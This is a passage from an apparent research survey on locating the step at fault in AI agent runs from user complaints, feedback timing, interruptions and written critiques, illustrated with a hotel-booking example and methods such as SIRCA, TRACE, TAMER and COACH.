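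The environment can also change between the original run and the replay. If Hotel A has sold out by then, the agent will choose another hotel, which may happen to be refundable, and the correction will seem to have worked. Running both groups at the same time helps, because they face the same websites. But this still tests the correction's effect now, which may differ from the effect it would have had in the original run.

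### Whether a located step helps repair

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that language models were poor at locating mistakes in their own solutions to short puzzles. But when the researchers told a model where its mistake was, without explaining it, and had the model try again from there, it corrected many of its wrong answers. It corrected fewer when it restarted from a random step.

Recent studies with agents usually supply an explanation along with the step, so they can't separate the effects of the two. *TRAJDEBUG* turned each diagnosis into advice and had the agent, GLM-5.1, attempt the failed task again. On customer-service and coding tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But advice from a single prompt to the same diagnosing model raised it to 87.3%, so the more accurate diagnoses added little. The study also didn't test a second attempt without advice,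 which would have succeeded on some of the tasks by luck.

Their other experiment avoids this problem by testing the advice on new tasks. They collected advice from failures on a third of the tasks and gave it all to the agent for the other two thirds. Success rose by 6.1 points on airline tasks, 6.6 on retail tasks and 4.5 on coding tasks, or about ten more tasks out of 176 in total. With advice from the single prompt, results ranged from 3.0 points worse to 3.9 better. This is better evidence that careful diagnosis helps, although the numbers are small and the benefit could come from the explanations alone.

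In their study of desktop agents, *CUADebug*, Zhang and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before the faulty step:

| Restart point | Information given to the agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled step | History of the run only | 13.9% |
| Human-labelled step | The agent's own diagnosis | 15.3% |
| Program's predicted step | The program's diagnosis | 28.5% |
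| Human-labelled step | The human diagnosis | 31.9% |

Restarting at the right place achieved little by itself. The agent did about twice as well when it also learned what had gone wrong and what to do instead. The conditions also used different prompt formats, which may account for some of the difference.

The third row is the most surprising because the program's diagnoses helped almost as much as the human ones, even though it matched the human label for the step in only 29.2% of these runs. A correct explanation may still help when the step is slightly off, especially if the agent restarts from before the real mistake and gets another chance at it. Some of the steps the program picked may also have been reasonable alternatives to the label.

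Zhang and colleagues also continued the same failed runs from the end of the original 50 steps, so that every condition began in the same state. The success rate was 12.5% with no diagnosis, 21.5% with the program's diagnosis and 29.2% with the human diagnosis. The better diagnosis made more difference here, perhaps because the agent had to undo the damage itself. One could measure what the location adds by keeping the explanation fixed and varying only the step given with it.

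## Locating the step from a complaint

The methods in the previous section have to work out what was wrong with a run before they can look for the cause. A user who complains has often already identified what was wrong, so a program can start from the place in the run that the user is talking about and trace the problem back. Few systems start from a complaint, and the two that look for the cause date from the second half of 2026.

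### Finding what a comment refers to

Language models seem to be good at matching a comment to the behaviour it describes. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to split each comment on an agent's run into separate points and match each point to the part of the run it was about. One complaint was that a web agent hadn't chosen an iPhone 14 or 15, and GPT-4o matched it to the moment when the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from a menu. People checked 40 matches from each of five sets of runs and judged 95% of them completely correct.

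Most of these comments were probably easier to match than ordinary complaints. In four of the five sets, they came from the paper's own authors, who had gone through the runs step by step and had been told to name specific behaviour. But the checkers also accepted 95% of the matches in the fifth set, where the comments came from the agent's users.

A correct match still leaves the cause to find, since "You booked March" would match the form or the report and not the plan.

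### Tracing the complaint back through the run

SIRCA, the method whose seven step roles appeared earlier, looks for the cause without running the agent again. Recall the agent in the example from Jiang and colleagues that assumed a parameter was 40 at step 5 and presented a wrong result at step 20. The user objects: "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" SIRCA would handle this complaint in five stages:

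1. A language model records what the user is objecting to (40), what they expected (42) and where the error is visible (step 20). It has to quote the run as evidence, and ordinary code rejects any quotation that doesn't match the text.
2. The program searches the agent's earlier steps for candidates. It keeps up to eight that share words, numbers, files or tools with the complaint or the visible error. A model then adds relevant steps that this search missed, drawing on the early, middle and late parts of the run.
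3. A model gives each candidate a role, along with scores for how far the step introduced the error and how far it inherited the error from earlier steps. Step 5 is the origin, step 12 passes the error on and step 20 exposes it. Step 15, a remark about the network connection, is irrelevant.
4. The program builds a graph in which arrows show the error passing from step to step and finally to the complaint. A missing action can have its own place in the graph, although it has no step number.
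5. A model proposes up to four hypothetical repairs. The program deletes the repaired steps from the graph and measures how much of the error's route to the complaint remains.

The search in stage 2 works best when the complaint contains specific values. Each candidate gets the score

$$\rho = L + \min(0.75,\; 0.2\,n) + \min(0.75,\; 0.25\,m)$$

where $L$ measures the overlap in words, $n$ is the number of shared numbers, and $m$ is the number of files and tools the step shares with the steps where the error is visible. "It went wrong after the search" contains no numbers. Its most useful word, "search", favours steps 3 and 8 of the Lyon booking, neither of which introduced an error. With only 12 steps, the two real errors would probably make the list anyway. In a run of 400 steps, they would depend on the model that looks for missed candidates.

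After stage 4, the program gives each step a responsibility score:

$$R = c \cdot \max\big(a(1-h),\; 0.05\big)\cdot P$$

Here $a$ is the degree to which the step introduced the error, $h$ is the degree to which it inherited the error, and $c$ is 1 if a quotation supports the assessment and 0 if not. $P$ is the strength of the step's best route to the complaint, calculated as the geometric mean of the arrow weights along that route. The table uses invented scores for the example. The arrow weights are 0.6 from step 5 to step 12, 0.6 from step 12 to step 20, and 0.9 from step 20 to the complaint.

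| Step | Introduced, $a$ | Inherited, $h$ | Route, $P$ | Responsibility, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, assumes 40 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 12, reuses 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 20, presents the result | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Step 5 gets by far the highest score, even though step 20 is closest to the complaint. A method that separates where an error began from where it appeared should give this result.

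The last stage can undo some of this work. SIRCA accepts a combination of repairs only if it removes at least 80% of the total route strength, which is $0.69+0.73+0.90=2.32$ in the example. Repairing step 5 removes only its own 0.69, or 30%, because steps 12 and 20 still have routes to the complaint. Deleting step 20 removes 100%, although that step only reported the result. SIRCA ranks acceptable combinations higher if they cover more of the top five candidates, and breaks ties by choosing fewer repairs. If the model proposes a separate repair for each step, the formulas therefore favour returning all three.

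### Results on fifty complaints

Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA on 50 agent runs from telecommunications work, each with explicit negative feedback from a user and one or more labelled causes. The comparison method had a language model read the whole run at once. In the table, precision ($P$) is the share of returned steps that were labelled causes, recall ($R$) is the share of labelled causes that the method returned, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. All figures are averages over runs, and those marked "about" are calculated from the relative improvements that Jiang and colleagues report.

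| Measure | SIRCA | Whole run at once |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 23.30% | about 21.3% |
| At least one correct step | 47.33% | about 42.0% |
| Recall | 36.43% | about 27.5% |
| Precision | 19.56% | 23.21% |

SIRCA found at least one cause in about 24 of the 50 runs, compared with 21 for the simpler method. It also returned more steps that were not at fault, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to keeping candidates too freely. A developer might accept these extra steps, but a training system that penalised every returned step would mostly penalise sound ones.

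Jiang and colleagues report no test with the complaints removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the complaints helped. SIRCA's advantage could come entirely from its graph and its longer list of candidates. One could test SIRCA on the same 50 runs with the real complaint, with no complaint, and with a complaint from a different run. The last condition would show whether SIRCA benefits from what the user said or only from the information that the run failed.

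Jiang and colleagues saw no clear link between a language model's general ability and its accuracy in locating errors. Across five models, SIRCA correctly identified at least one step at fault in 40% to 50% of runs.

SIRCA's results on Who&When provide no evidence about complaints, because those runs don't contain any. The program adds a synthetic message based on what is known about the failure. An extra stage, which also has the correct answer to the task, then picks a single step. In this setup, SIRCA found the labelled step in 44.4% of the runs by generated teams and about 24% of the runs by the hand-built team. FALAT and EMFA scored higher on both sets of runs without the correct answer.

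### Expected X but got Y

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) reduces the user's correction to one sentence, "expected X but got Y". (The system is unrelated to the training method of the same name by Tao, Peng and colleagues.) A language model then reads the run in a single pass, from the agent's answer back to the original request. It looks for the earliest step whose output contains the discrepancy but whose input doesn't, since later steps with the same discrepancy only passed it on.

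In the paper's worked example, a clerk asks a finance agent to check an invoice for $45,000. At step 2 the agent opens a procedure that requires only standard approval for invoices under $50,000. A newer policy has lowered the limit to $25,000, but nobody has updated the procedure. At step 3 a database returns a flag that marks this supplier's invoices for procurement review, and the agent ignores it because the procedure doesn't cover it. Every tool runs without an error. The clerk comes back after an audit and complains that invoices over $25,000 need extra approval.

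The system works backwards from this complaint and assigns 85% of the responsibility to step 2, treating the ignored flag as a consequence of the outdated procedure. Its purpose is to find which document, prompt or tool description someone should fix. Although one could also blame the agent for ignoring the flag, correcting the procedure would prevent the same mistake with other invoices.

The rule works well for one error in the Lyon booking. Tracing "expected May but got March" back through the report, the form and the hotel search leads to the plan at step 2, where the input has May and the output has March. The rule needs more care with "expected free cancellation but got a non-refundable room", because the word "non-refundable" leads to the hotel's accurate page rather than the false note. The complaint "It went wrong after the search" contains no X or Y to look for.

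Zhao, Misra and Pandey tested the method on 60 synthetic runs of 2 to 16 steps, each with a planted fault and a user who complains about the result. They report that it found the exact step in 72.7% of runs (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%) and included it among its top three in 85%. The 72.7% can't be a share of all 60 runs, since 43 runs would be 71.7% and 44 would be 73.3%, so it may come from a smaller subset.

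Accuracy was much lower on longer runs. In a separate comparison on ten runs of 14 or 15 steps, the method found the step at fault 40% of the time. Judging each step separately found it only 20% of the time, because faulty content that passes through several steps makes all of them look wrong.

Finding the exact step wasn't always necessary for a repair. Another part of the system reads the agent's documents and prompts before recommending a change, and it recommended the right change 67% of the time even when the diagnosis named the wrong step. It can also look for a document that the agent should have read but never opened, which the run can't show. In such cases, the diagnosing model is instructed to choose the earliest step where the agent should have looked further.

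The 72.7% isn't comparable with SIRCA's 47.33%. The synthetic runs have one known cause each, and most are very short (60% have eight steps or fewer). The telecom runs come from actual work, people had to decide what caused each failure, and some have several labelled causes. The measures also differ, since SIRCA could return several steps and its answer counted as correct if at least one was right. Zhao, Misra and Pandey report no test with the user's correction removed, so their result doesn't show how much a complaint helps either.

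### Weighing two readings of the same complaint

Neither system has a rule for interpreting a phrase such as "after the search", or keeps a probability for each way of reading it. Bayes' rule offers a simple way to do both. If $s$ is the step behind the user's problem and $c$ is the complaint, then

$$P(s \mid c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,P(c \mid s')}$$

The prior $P(s)$ is the probability, before anyone reads the complaint, that step $s$ is at fault. It could come from one of the methods in the previous section. The likelihood $P(c \mid s)$ is the probability that the user would make complaint $c$ if step $s$ were at fault.

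The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a program has read the Lyon booking and rates the wrong month as the most likely fault. The user says, "It went wrong after the search." Read loosely, this could well be a complaint about the dates, because the wrong month became visible after the search, but the words fit the false note at step 7 better.

| Step | Prior | Chance of this complaint | Product | Probability after the complaint |
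|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the wrong month | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 7, the false note | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| All others | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The complaint doubles the probability of step 7 and makes the other ten steps much less likely, but step 2 remains the best guess. If "after the search" is instead read literally, as ruling out anything earlier, the chance of this complaint given step 2 is 0. The remaining products are 0.12 and 0.03, so the probability of step 7 rises to $0.12/0.15 = 0.8$ and the other ten steps share 0.2.

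A program can also combine the two readings. If the user means the words literally with probability $w$, the product for step 2 becomes $0.15(1-w)$, which falls below step 7's 0.12 once $w$ exceeds 0.2. With these numbers, the best guess depends on whether more than one user in five speaks literally, and nobody seems to have measured how often users do.

### What one question adds

Asking "Is the problem the dates or the cancellation terms?" can separate the two errors. Suppose that when the problem is at one of these two steps, 95% of users give the matching answer and 5% give the wrong one. When the problem is at another step, suppose 20% say "the dates", 20% say "the terms" and 60% say "neither".

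On the tolerant reading, the answer "the dates" raises step 2 from 50% to 92%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

The answer "the terms" raises step 7 from 40% to 89%. In practice the question should also allow "both".

Under the literal reading, the program gives step 2 a probability of 0, and the user's answer can't raise it because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. If the user answers "the dates", the program divides the probability equally between step 7 and the ten other steps, leaving step 2, the step actually at fault, at 0. If the program had allowed a 10% chance that the user was speaking loosely, the same answer would have brought step 2 back to 54%.

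We can use the same numbers to work out when a question is worth asking. On the tolerant reading, choosing step 2 without asking is right 50% of the time. After an answer, the program would correctly choose step 2 or step 7 in $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$ of cases. Asking is worthwhile if it burdens the user less than 35.5% as much as a wrong location would. The literal program would gain nothing by asking, because step 7 would still be its best single choice after either answer.

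*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to an agent's decision to ask. Its tests use a language model to simulate users. The model is told that it knows exactly what it meant, and when the agent misunderstands, it writes one sentence pointing the agent towards the right meaning. Real users often know less about what went wrong inside a run. The question about the Lyon booking avoids this problem because the user only has to say what they dislike about the result, and the program then looks for the step.

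### Whether agents ask

Language models can often recognise ambiguity, but they rarely ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, a 2026 study, models almost always answered ambiguous questions, even those they could correctly label as ambiguous when asked. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions that came without context. The study used ordinary questions rather than complaints about a run, and newer models may ask more often.

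Coding agents also fail to ask useful questions. *ClarEval* (2026) describes three ways they mishandle ambiguous terms:

- The agent silently chooses a meaning, for instance by taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values.
- It asks something generic, such as "Can you provide more details?"
- It invents a condition, for instance by assuming that the data is already sorted.

Generic questions fail in this test partly because the simulated user gives specific details only when the agent asks for them. A real person might answer "What is wrong with the booking?" with the right information. If they don't, naming the errors the program has already found gives them something to recognise. The question should also offer "something else", so that they don't have to choose between two wrong suggestions.

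People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a task where a builder places blocks on instruction. When it was unclear which block an instruction meant by "the previous one", the human builder guessed, had to revise the work and then asked, "like that?" Another instruction was to do the same thing on the other side. The human went ahead and later found that a lot of work had to be mirrored, while a language model asked what "the other side" meant before starting.

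Guessing first is reasonable when a mistake wastes only a few blocks. A debugging program can also try a repair in a copy of the environment and show the user the result. It shouldn't guess if the repair means paying for another hotel room, or if the guess will change how the agent behaves for everyone.

### Letting people mark the step

A user who can see the run could also point to the problem directly. This removes the doubt about which search they mean, but they have to find it first.

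In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present AGDebugger, a tool that lets people return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit that message and continue from there. They tested it with 14 people at Microsoft who all had experience with language models. Six looked for errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. They had 15 minutes for each run, once with the full tool and once with a version that couldn't reset messages or show an overview of the run.

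Participants spent most of that time reading. They took about ten minutes on average before they tried any edits, and they described the errors equally well with either version. Five of the six still preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit a message and see what happened next.

The other eight participants received a list of the errors the first group found, then had 30 minutes to steer one run to the correct answer. Only two succeeded. Both had edited messages near the beginning, one by telling the agents to use code instead of searching the web and the other by simplifying the plan. Several participants couldn't tell whether an edit made a difference, partly because the agents might have behaved differently the second time anyway. So a list of errors was not enough for most participants to repair the run, even with a tool that let them change any message.

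A clearer display can make errors easier to find. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95% right with the diagrams, at 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with ordinary logs, at 99.7 seconds per question.

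Choosing from a few possible answers is easier than finding an error in a complete run, and each question covered only part of a session. The red marks also wouldn't help with the Lyon booking, because none of the agent's actions triggered an error message, including when it wrote "March" and "free cancellation".

VibeTrace lets users comment on a part of the run or start a new branch from any earlier action. One participant used a branch after the agent built a web page in a style they disliked, without asking about the design. The participant went back to just before the building began, which kept the useful discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The branch point showed where the agent should have asked about the design, which no single recorded step could have shown.

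Yan and colleagues also tested whether feedback on past runs could help an agent with later programming tasks. On 20 tasks, each repeated five times, the agent passed 68% with lessons from feedback and 65% without lessons. But the feedback consisted of standard messages that a program chose according to whether the code had passed its tests. The experiment did not include comments attached to particular parts of a run, so it did not test whether marking a step improves what an agent learns.

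Tools for research annotators suggest ways to reduce the reading. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) labeled failed search runs that averaged 73.1 messages. A language model first proposed a few regions where the critical error might be, with a reason for each. The annotators could accept a region, change its boundaries, move the critical step to an earlier decision or reject the proposal. In the *CUADebug* interface, Zhang and colleagues also asked annotators to write what the agent should have done differently at the step they chose. This question would be useful for users too, because their answer may describe a missing action, which they can't click on.

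These tools can cause anchoring, so they should at least record where each answer came from. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool that keeps the model's suggestions separate from human decisions and never lets a suggestion overwrite a decision. It also calculates the agreement between any two annotators, human or AI. In a small test, two models labelled six runs and agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. Two models can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a user would agree with them.

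The most promising design may be to let users mark where they noticed the problem, without asking them to identify its cause. In the Lyon example, the user could click on "14 to 16 March" in the final report and write "wrong month". The click identifies the visible error, which SIRCA would otherwise have to infer, and the comment supplies the discrepancy that Zhao, Misra and Pandey's method requires. The program can then trace the month back to step 2 and show the user that step beside the original request.

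## Assigning feedback to steps by when it arrives

In early systems for training agents from human feedback, a person watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for "good" and another for "bad". The program used the time of the key press to work out which action the person meant, assuming it was one of the most recent.

### TAMER and reaction times

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, the best-known system of this kind. TAMER learns to predict the feedback each action would get, then chooses the action with the best predicted feedback. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer makes credit assignment much easier, because the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects and responds soon after it. But people still take a moment to react, and in one test game, where a car rocks back and forth to climb a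 hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action.

TAMER treats the delay as random. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds between an action and the person's response. If feedback arrives at time $T$, a step that lasted from time $a$ to time $b$ gets the credit

$$c = \int_{T-b}^{T-a} f(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the person was responding to that step, assuming they were responding to exactly one step. Knox and Stone set the density to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, since people can't react faster than that.

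Suppose that delays are uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, steps last 0.3 seconds, and the person presses "bad" at 3.0 seconds. The density is then $1/0.6$ throughout that range, and three steps share the credit:

| Step | Delay if the person meant this step | Part between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 1/3 |
| 2.4 to 2.7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1/2 |
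| 2.7 to 3.0 seconds | 0 to 0.3 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1/6 |

The most recent step gets the least credit, because the person had hardly any time to react to it. TAMER then adjusts its predictions in proportion to these credits.

Nineteen people trained agents to drive the car this way. Over 20 attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the four trainers without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

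### COACH and fading traces

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, presented COACH, which changes the agent's policy directly. It keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which older ones gradually fade. At each time step $t$, COACH updates the trace $e$ and then the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

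The gradient term is the change in $\theta$ that would make action $a_{t-d}$ more likely in situation $s_{t-d}$. The update skips the last $d$ steps to allow for reaction time, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $f$ is the feedback. A negative $f$ makes the actions in the trace less likely, with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on going back in time.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, with $d=6$ steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, they set $\lambda$ to 0.9999, so the weight took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a ball to lure the robot to a cylinder and gave it +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER couldn't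 learn this because it had no way to reward a long sequence of actions.

In effect, the trainer could choose how far back praise applied. Negative feedback had no long trace, so it applied only to the last couple of seconds.

Another of their experiments suggests that people judge an action against what they have come to expect, so even a perfectly timed "bad" isn't an absolute rating of the action. Online participants trained a virtual dog and rated the same mediocre first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, but −18.3 if it had already been behaving in the same mediocre way.

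### When a program ignores the delay

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, measured the effect of treating delayed feedback as immediate. Their agent had to reach a goal five steps away in an 8-by-8 maze. A simulated observer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. The feedback came immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. A program that treats all feedback as immediate therefore attaches 70% of it to the wrong step.

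They averaged results over 30 runs. When there was no delay, an agent that simply added the feedback to its ordinary reward learned better than one without feedback. With the delay, it did about as well as if it had received no feedback at all. (Elsewhere in the paper, Arakawa and colleagues say that ignoring the delay could make human feedback harmful overall, but the maze results they describe show only that the benefit disappeared.)

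Their own method did best even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. It also learned from human feedback and ordinary rewards separately and gradually reduced the influence of the feedback, so its lead doesn't come only from how it handled delay.

### A complaint after the run has ended

All three methods assume that feedback concerns recent behaviour. This is reasonable when someone is watching a robot, but it fails for the Lyon booking. If the user reads the final report and complains 30 seconds later, TAMER would assign all the blame to the report, because a step lasts until the next one begins and the report would still be the current step. A fading trace would spread the blame over more steps. The table shows each step's share if the trace covers all 12 steps and fades once per step.

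| Step | TAMER, delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | Trace with $\lambda=0.95$ | Trace with $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the wrong month | 0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| 7, the false note | 0% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 11, the payment | 0% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| 12, the report | 100% | 10.9% | 40.1% |

Changing $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem. If the trace fades at all, the report gets more blame than the payment, and the payment gets more than either real error. If the trace doesn't fade, every step gets the same blame, as in training from one verdict.

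Long runs make this much worse. In the study of 95 failed runs, the median position of the fault was 18% of the way through. If the fault in a run of 426 steps comes at that point, a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$ assigns the faulty step less than a billionth of the blame.

A complaint can come late because the error takes time to become visible, the user takes time to notice it, and then the user takes time to respond. Reaction-time methods model only the delay in responding. One could stretch the delay distribution to several minutes, which is closer to how long people took to report serious software problems, but the time an error takes to become visible depends on the run. For example, a wrong month might show up at the next step or only in the final report.

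Knox and Stone were aware of this limit. They left adapting TAMER to tasks where the trainer can't see some of the behaviour, or where results come late, to future work. TAMER also makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Most objections to coding agents arrive after the agent has stopped. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, about a tenth as often as they pushed back afterwards. The timing of a late objection can still help locate the step at fault if the turn was short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so a user who objects straight afterwards is probably talking about one of a few steps. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 55 minutes, and the timing of an objection does very little to narrow down the step in turns that long.

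### Interruptions as a training signal

Someone who stops an agent while it is working gives a much better clue about timing. Most of the research that trains on this clue involves robots. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, had a person watch a robot arm learn tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, and take control when it was about to fail. The last three actions before each takeover lost some reward:

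$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

The action just before the takeover gets a penalty of 0.05, and the two actions before that get 0.03 and 0.018. To keep the penalties from outweighing the reward of 10 for success, they are small and apply only to the first two takeovers in each attempt. The robot learned an easy version of the peg task perfectly in 8 minutes with these penalties, whereas without them it reached 92% and was still unreliable after 30 minutes.

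The robot also learned by imitating what the person did after taking over. Without that, it reached only 20%, so the demonstration of what to do was worth more than the timing of the takeover. (The researchers ran these comparisons on one task only.)

The penalties worked even though they make no allowance for reaction time. The robot acted seven times a second, so a person who took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react would be responding to an action roughly one to six actions earlier. The penalties probably helped because neighbouring movements of a robot arm are very similar, so discouraging one also discourages the others. But neighbouring steps of a language-model agent often have nothing in common. In the Lyon run, a penalty placed one step away from the false note would discourage a good search for reviews.

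An interruption can also help a program avoid rewarding the wrong steps. If a person rescues a failing run and the task then succeeds, ordinary training would reward the whole run, including the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, splits the run at the intervention and credits the outcome only to what the robot did after the person handed back control. An earlier robot system called Sirius, as Iavorskaia and colleagues describe it, learns by imitation and ignores a fixed number of actions before each intervention. Ignoring those actions doesn't require knowing which of them was wrong, and seems safer than penalizing them.

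### What people are reacting to when they step in

The last action before an interruption is often not what the person objected to. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. With a separately trained model of each task, the researchers could estimate how good each action was and how much progress the robot had made.

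The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. People tended to intervene after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. The table compares three rules for predicting when people would intervene. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Prediction rule | Precision | Recall |
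|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress is the better predictor, but most of its predictions were still wrong. The study's protocol may have favoured it, since participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Blaming the robot's last action would still often have been a mistake, because the person's own action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

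People also step in because of something the agent hasn't done yet. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, models the person as predicting the robot's next action and deciding whether to prevent it. Such an intervention comes before the step it's about, so its delay is negative, which TAMER's density rules out. Huq, Wang and colleagues (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks, and some stopped the agent in advance to avoid mistakes they couldn't undo.

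Huq and colleagues also found that people differ in when they intervene. One group intervened early and briefly, then gave control back, while another rarely intervened until late in the task and then usually finished it themselves. A program that assumed the same delay for everyone would assign the second group's objections to steps too late in the run. It could instead learn each user's habits, though it would need more than one complaint from them.

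Many interruptions involve no blame. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on this last kind of interruption, with simulated users who add, revise or withdraw a requirement partway through a task. Penalising the steps before such a change would punish work that was correct when the agent did it.

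For coding agents, hindsight can help separate these cases. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a separate model to check each proposed action and either allow it, send it back with feedback, or pause and ask the user. The training labels are based on what happened later, which can include how a person responded, and on whether the agent could have recovered by itself. The moment when someone interrupted is then one piece of evidence about where stepping in would have helped.

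### What the user had on screen

Reaction time matters much less for slow agents. If each step takes 30 seconds and people react within 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, less than 2% of responses will arrive during the next step. Reading and understanding a step takes longer than reacting to it, but a record of what was on screen still shows which steps the user could have seen.

Suppose the Lyon user is watching live, presses stop at step 10 while the agent is filling in the form, and says only "No, that's wrong." TAMER would assign the complaint to step 10, where the agent correctly copied the dates from its plan. But if the form shows the March dates and not the cancellation terms, the user is probably objecting to the month. A program can then trace "March" from the form back to step 2.

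The timing would add little if the user had said "wrong month". *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found something similar when people corrected a robot's movements. Knowing when a correction began helped a program infer the person's goal early on, but added little once the correction was complete. Timing is therefore probably most useful for vague complaints, provided the user was watching.

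## Training on the words of a complaint

The timing of a complaint helps little once a long run has ended, so a training system has to use what the user said. It can use a language model to identify the words or steps that the criticism blames, or it can measure how the agent's probabilities change when the criticism is added to its input. In most tests of either approach, the criticism came from language models, not from users.

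### From a critique to marked words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, start from a written critique of a single answer. GPT-4o reasons about the answer, writes a critique, and quotes the good and bad passages that the critique supports. A smaller model learns to do the same, and then marks new answers during training. Each token in a good passage gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. If $\delta_t$ is the reward for token $y_t$ in an answer to request $x$, the critique pushes the policy's parameters in the direction

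$$\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The full method also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens.

The table compares the smaller model's bad passages with GPT-4o's, token by token, and treats GPT-4o's as correct. The last column gives the agreement with human annotations that Wang and colleagues report.

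| Kind of answer | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.58 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Answers to general questions | 0.46 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Code | 0.84 | 0.71 | 94% |

On general questions, more than half of the tokens marked as bad were ones GPT-4o hadn't marked. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed error only weakens the update, while a misplaced penalty pushes the model in the wrong direction. The penalties here were poorly placed by that standard, but the trained model still scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests, compared with 32.4 after ordinary training with one score per answer. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the penalties were in the right places.

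The explanation seems to matter as much as the marking. When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining what was wrong, the trained model's average score on coding tests fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the untrained model's 61.1%.

Marked passages have to be exact quotations from the answer, so a critique can't mark something the answer left out. In one example, a function had to test two strings of brackets joined in either order, but the code never joined them. The critique described the missing test, but the penalty went to a loop that read the first string, because that was the closest code the model had written. In the Lyon booking, a critique of the final report could mark "14 to 16 March", but it couldn't mark the plan that the month came from, because the plan isn't in the report.

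### From written criteria to steps

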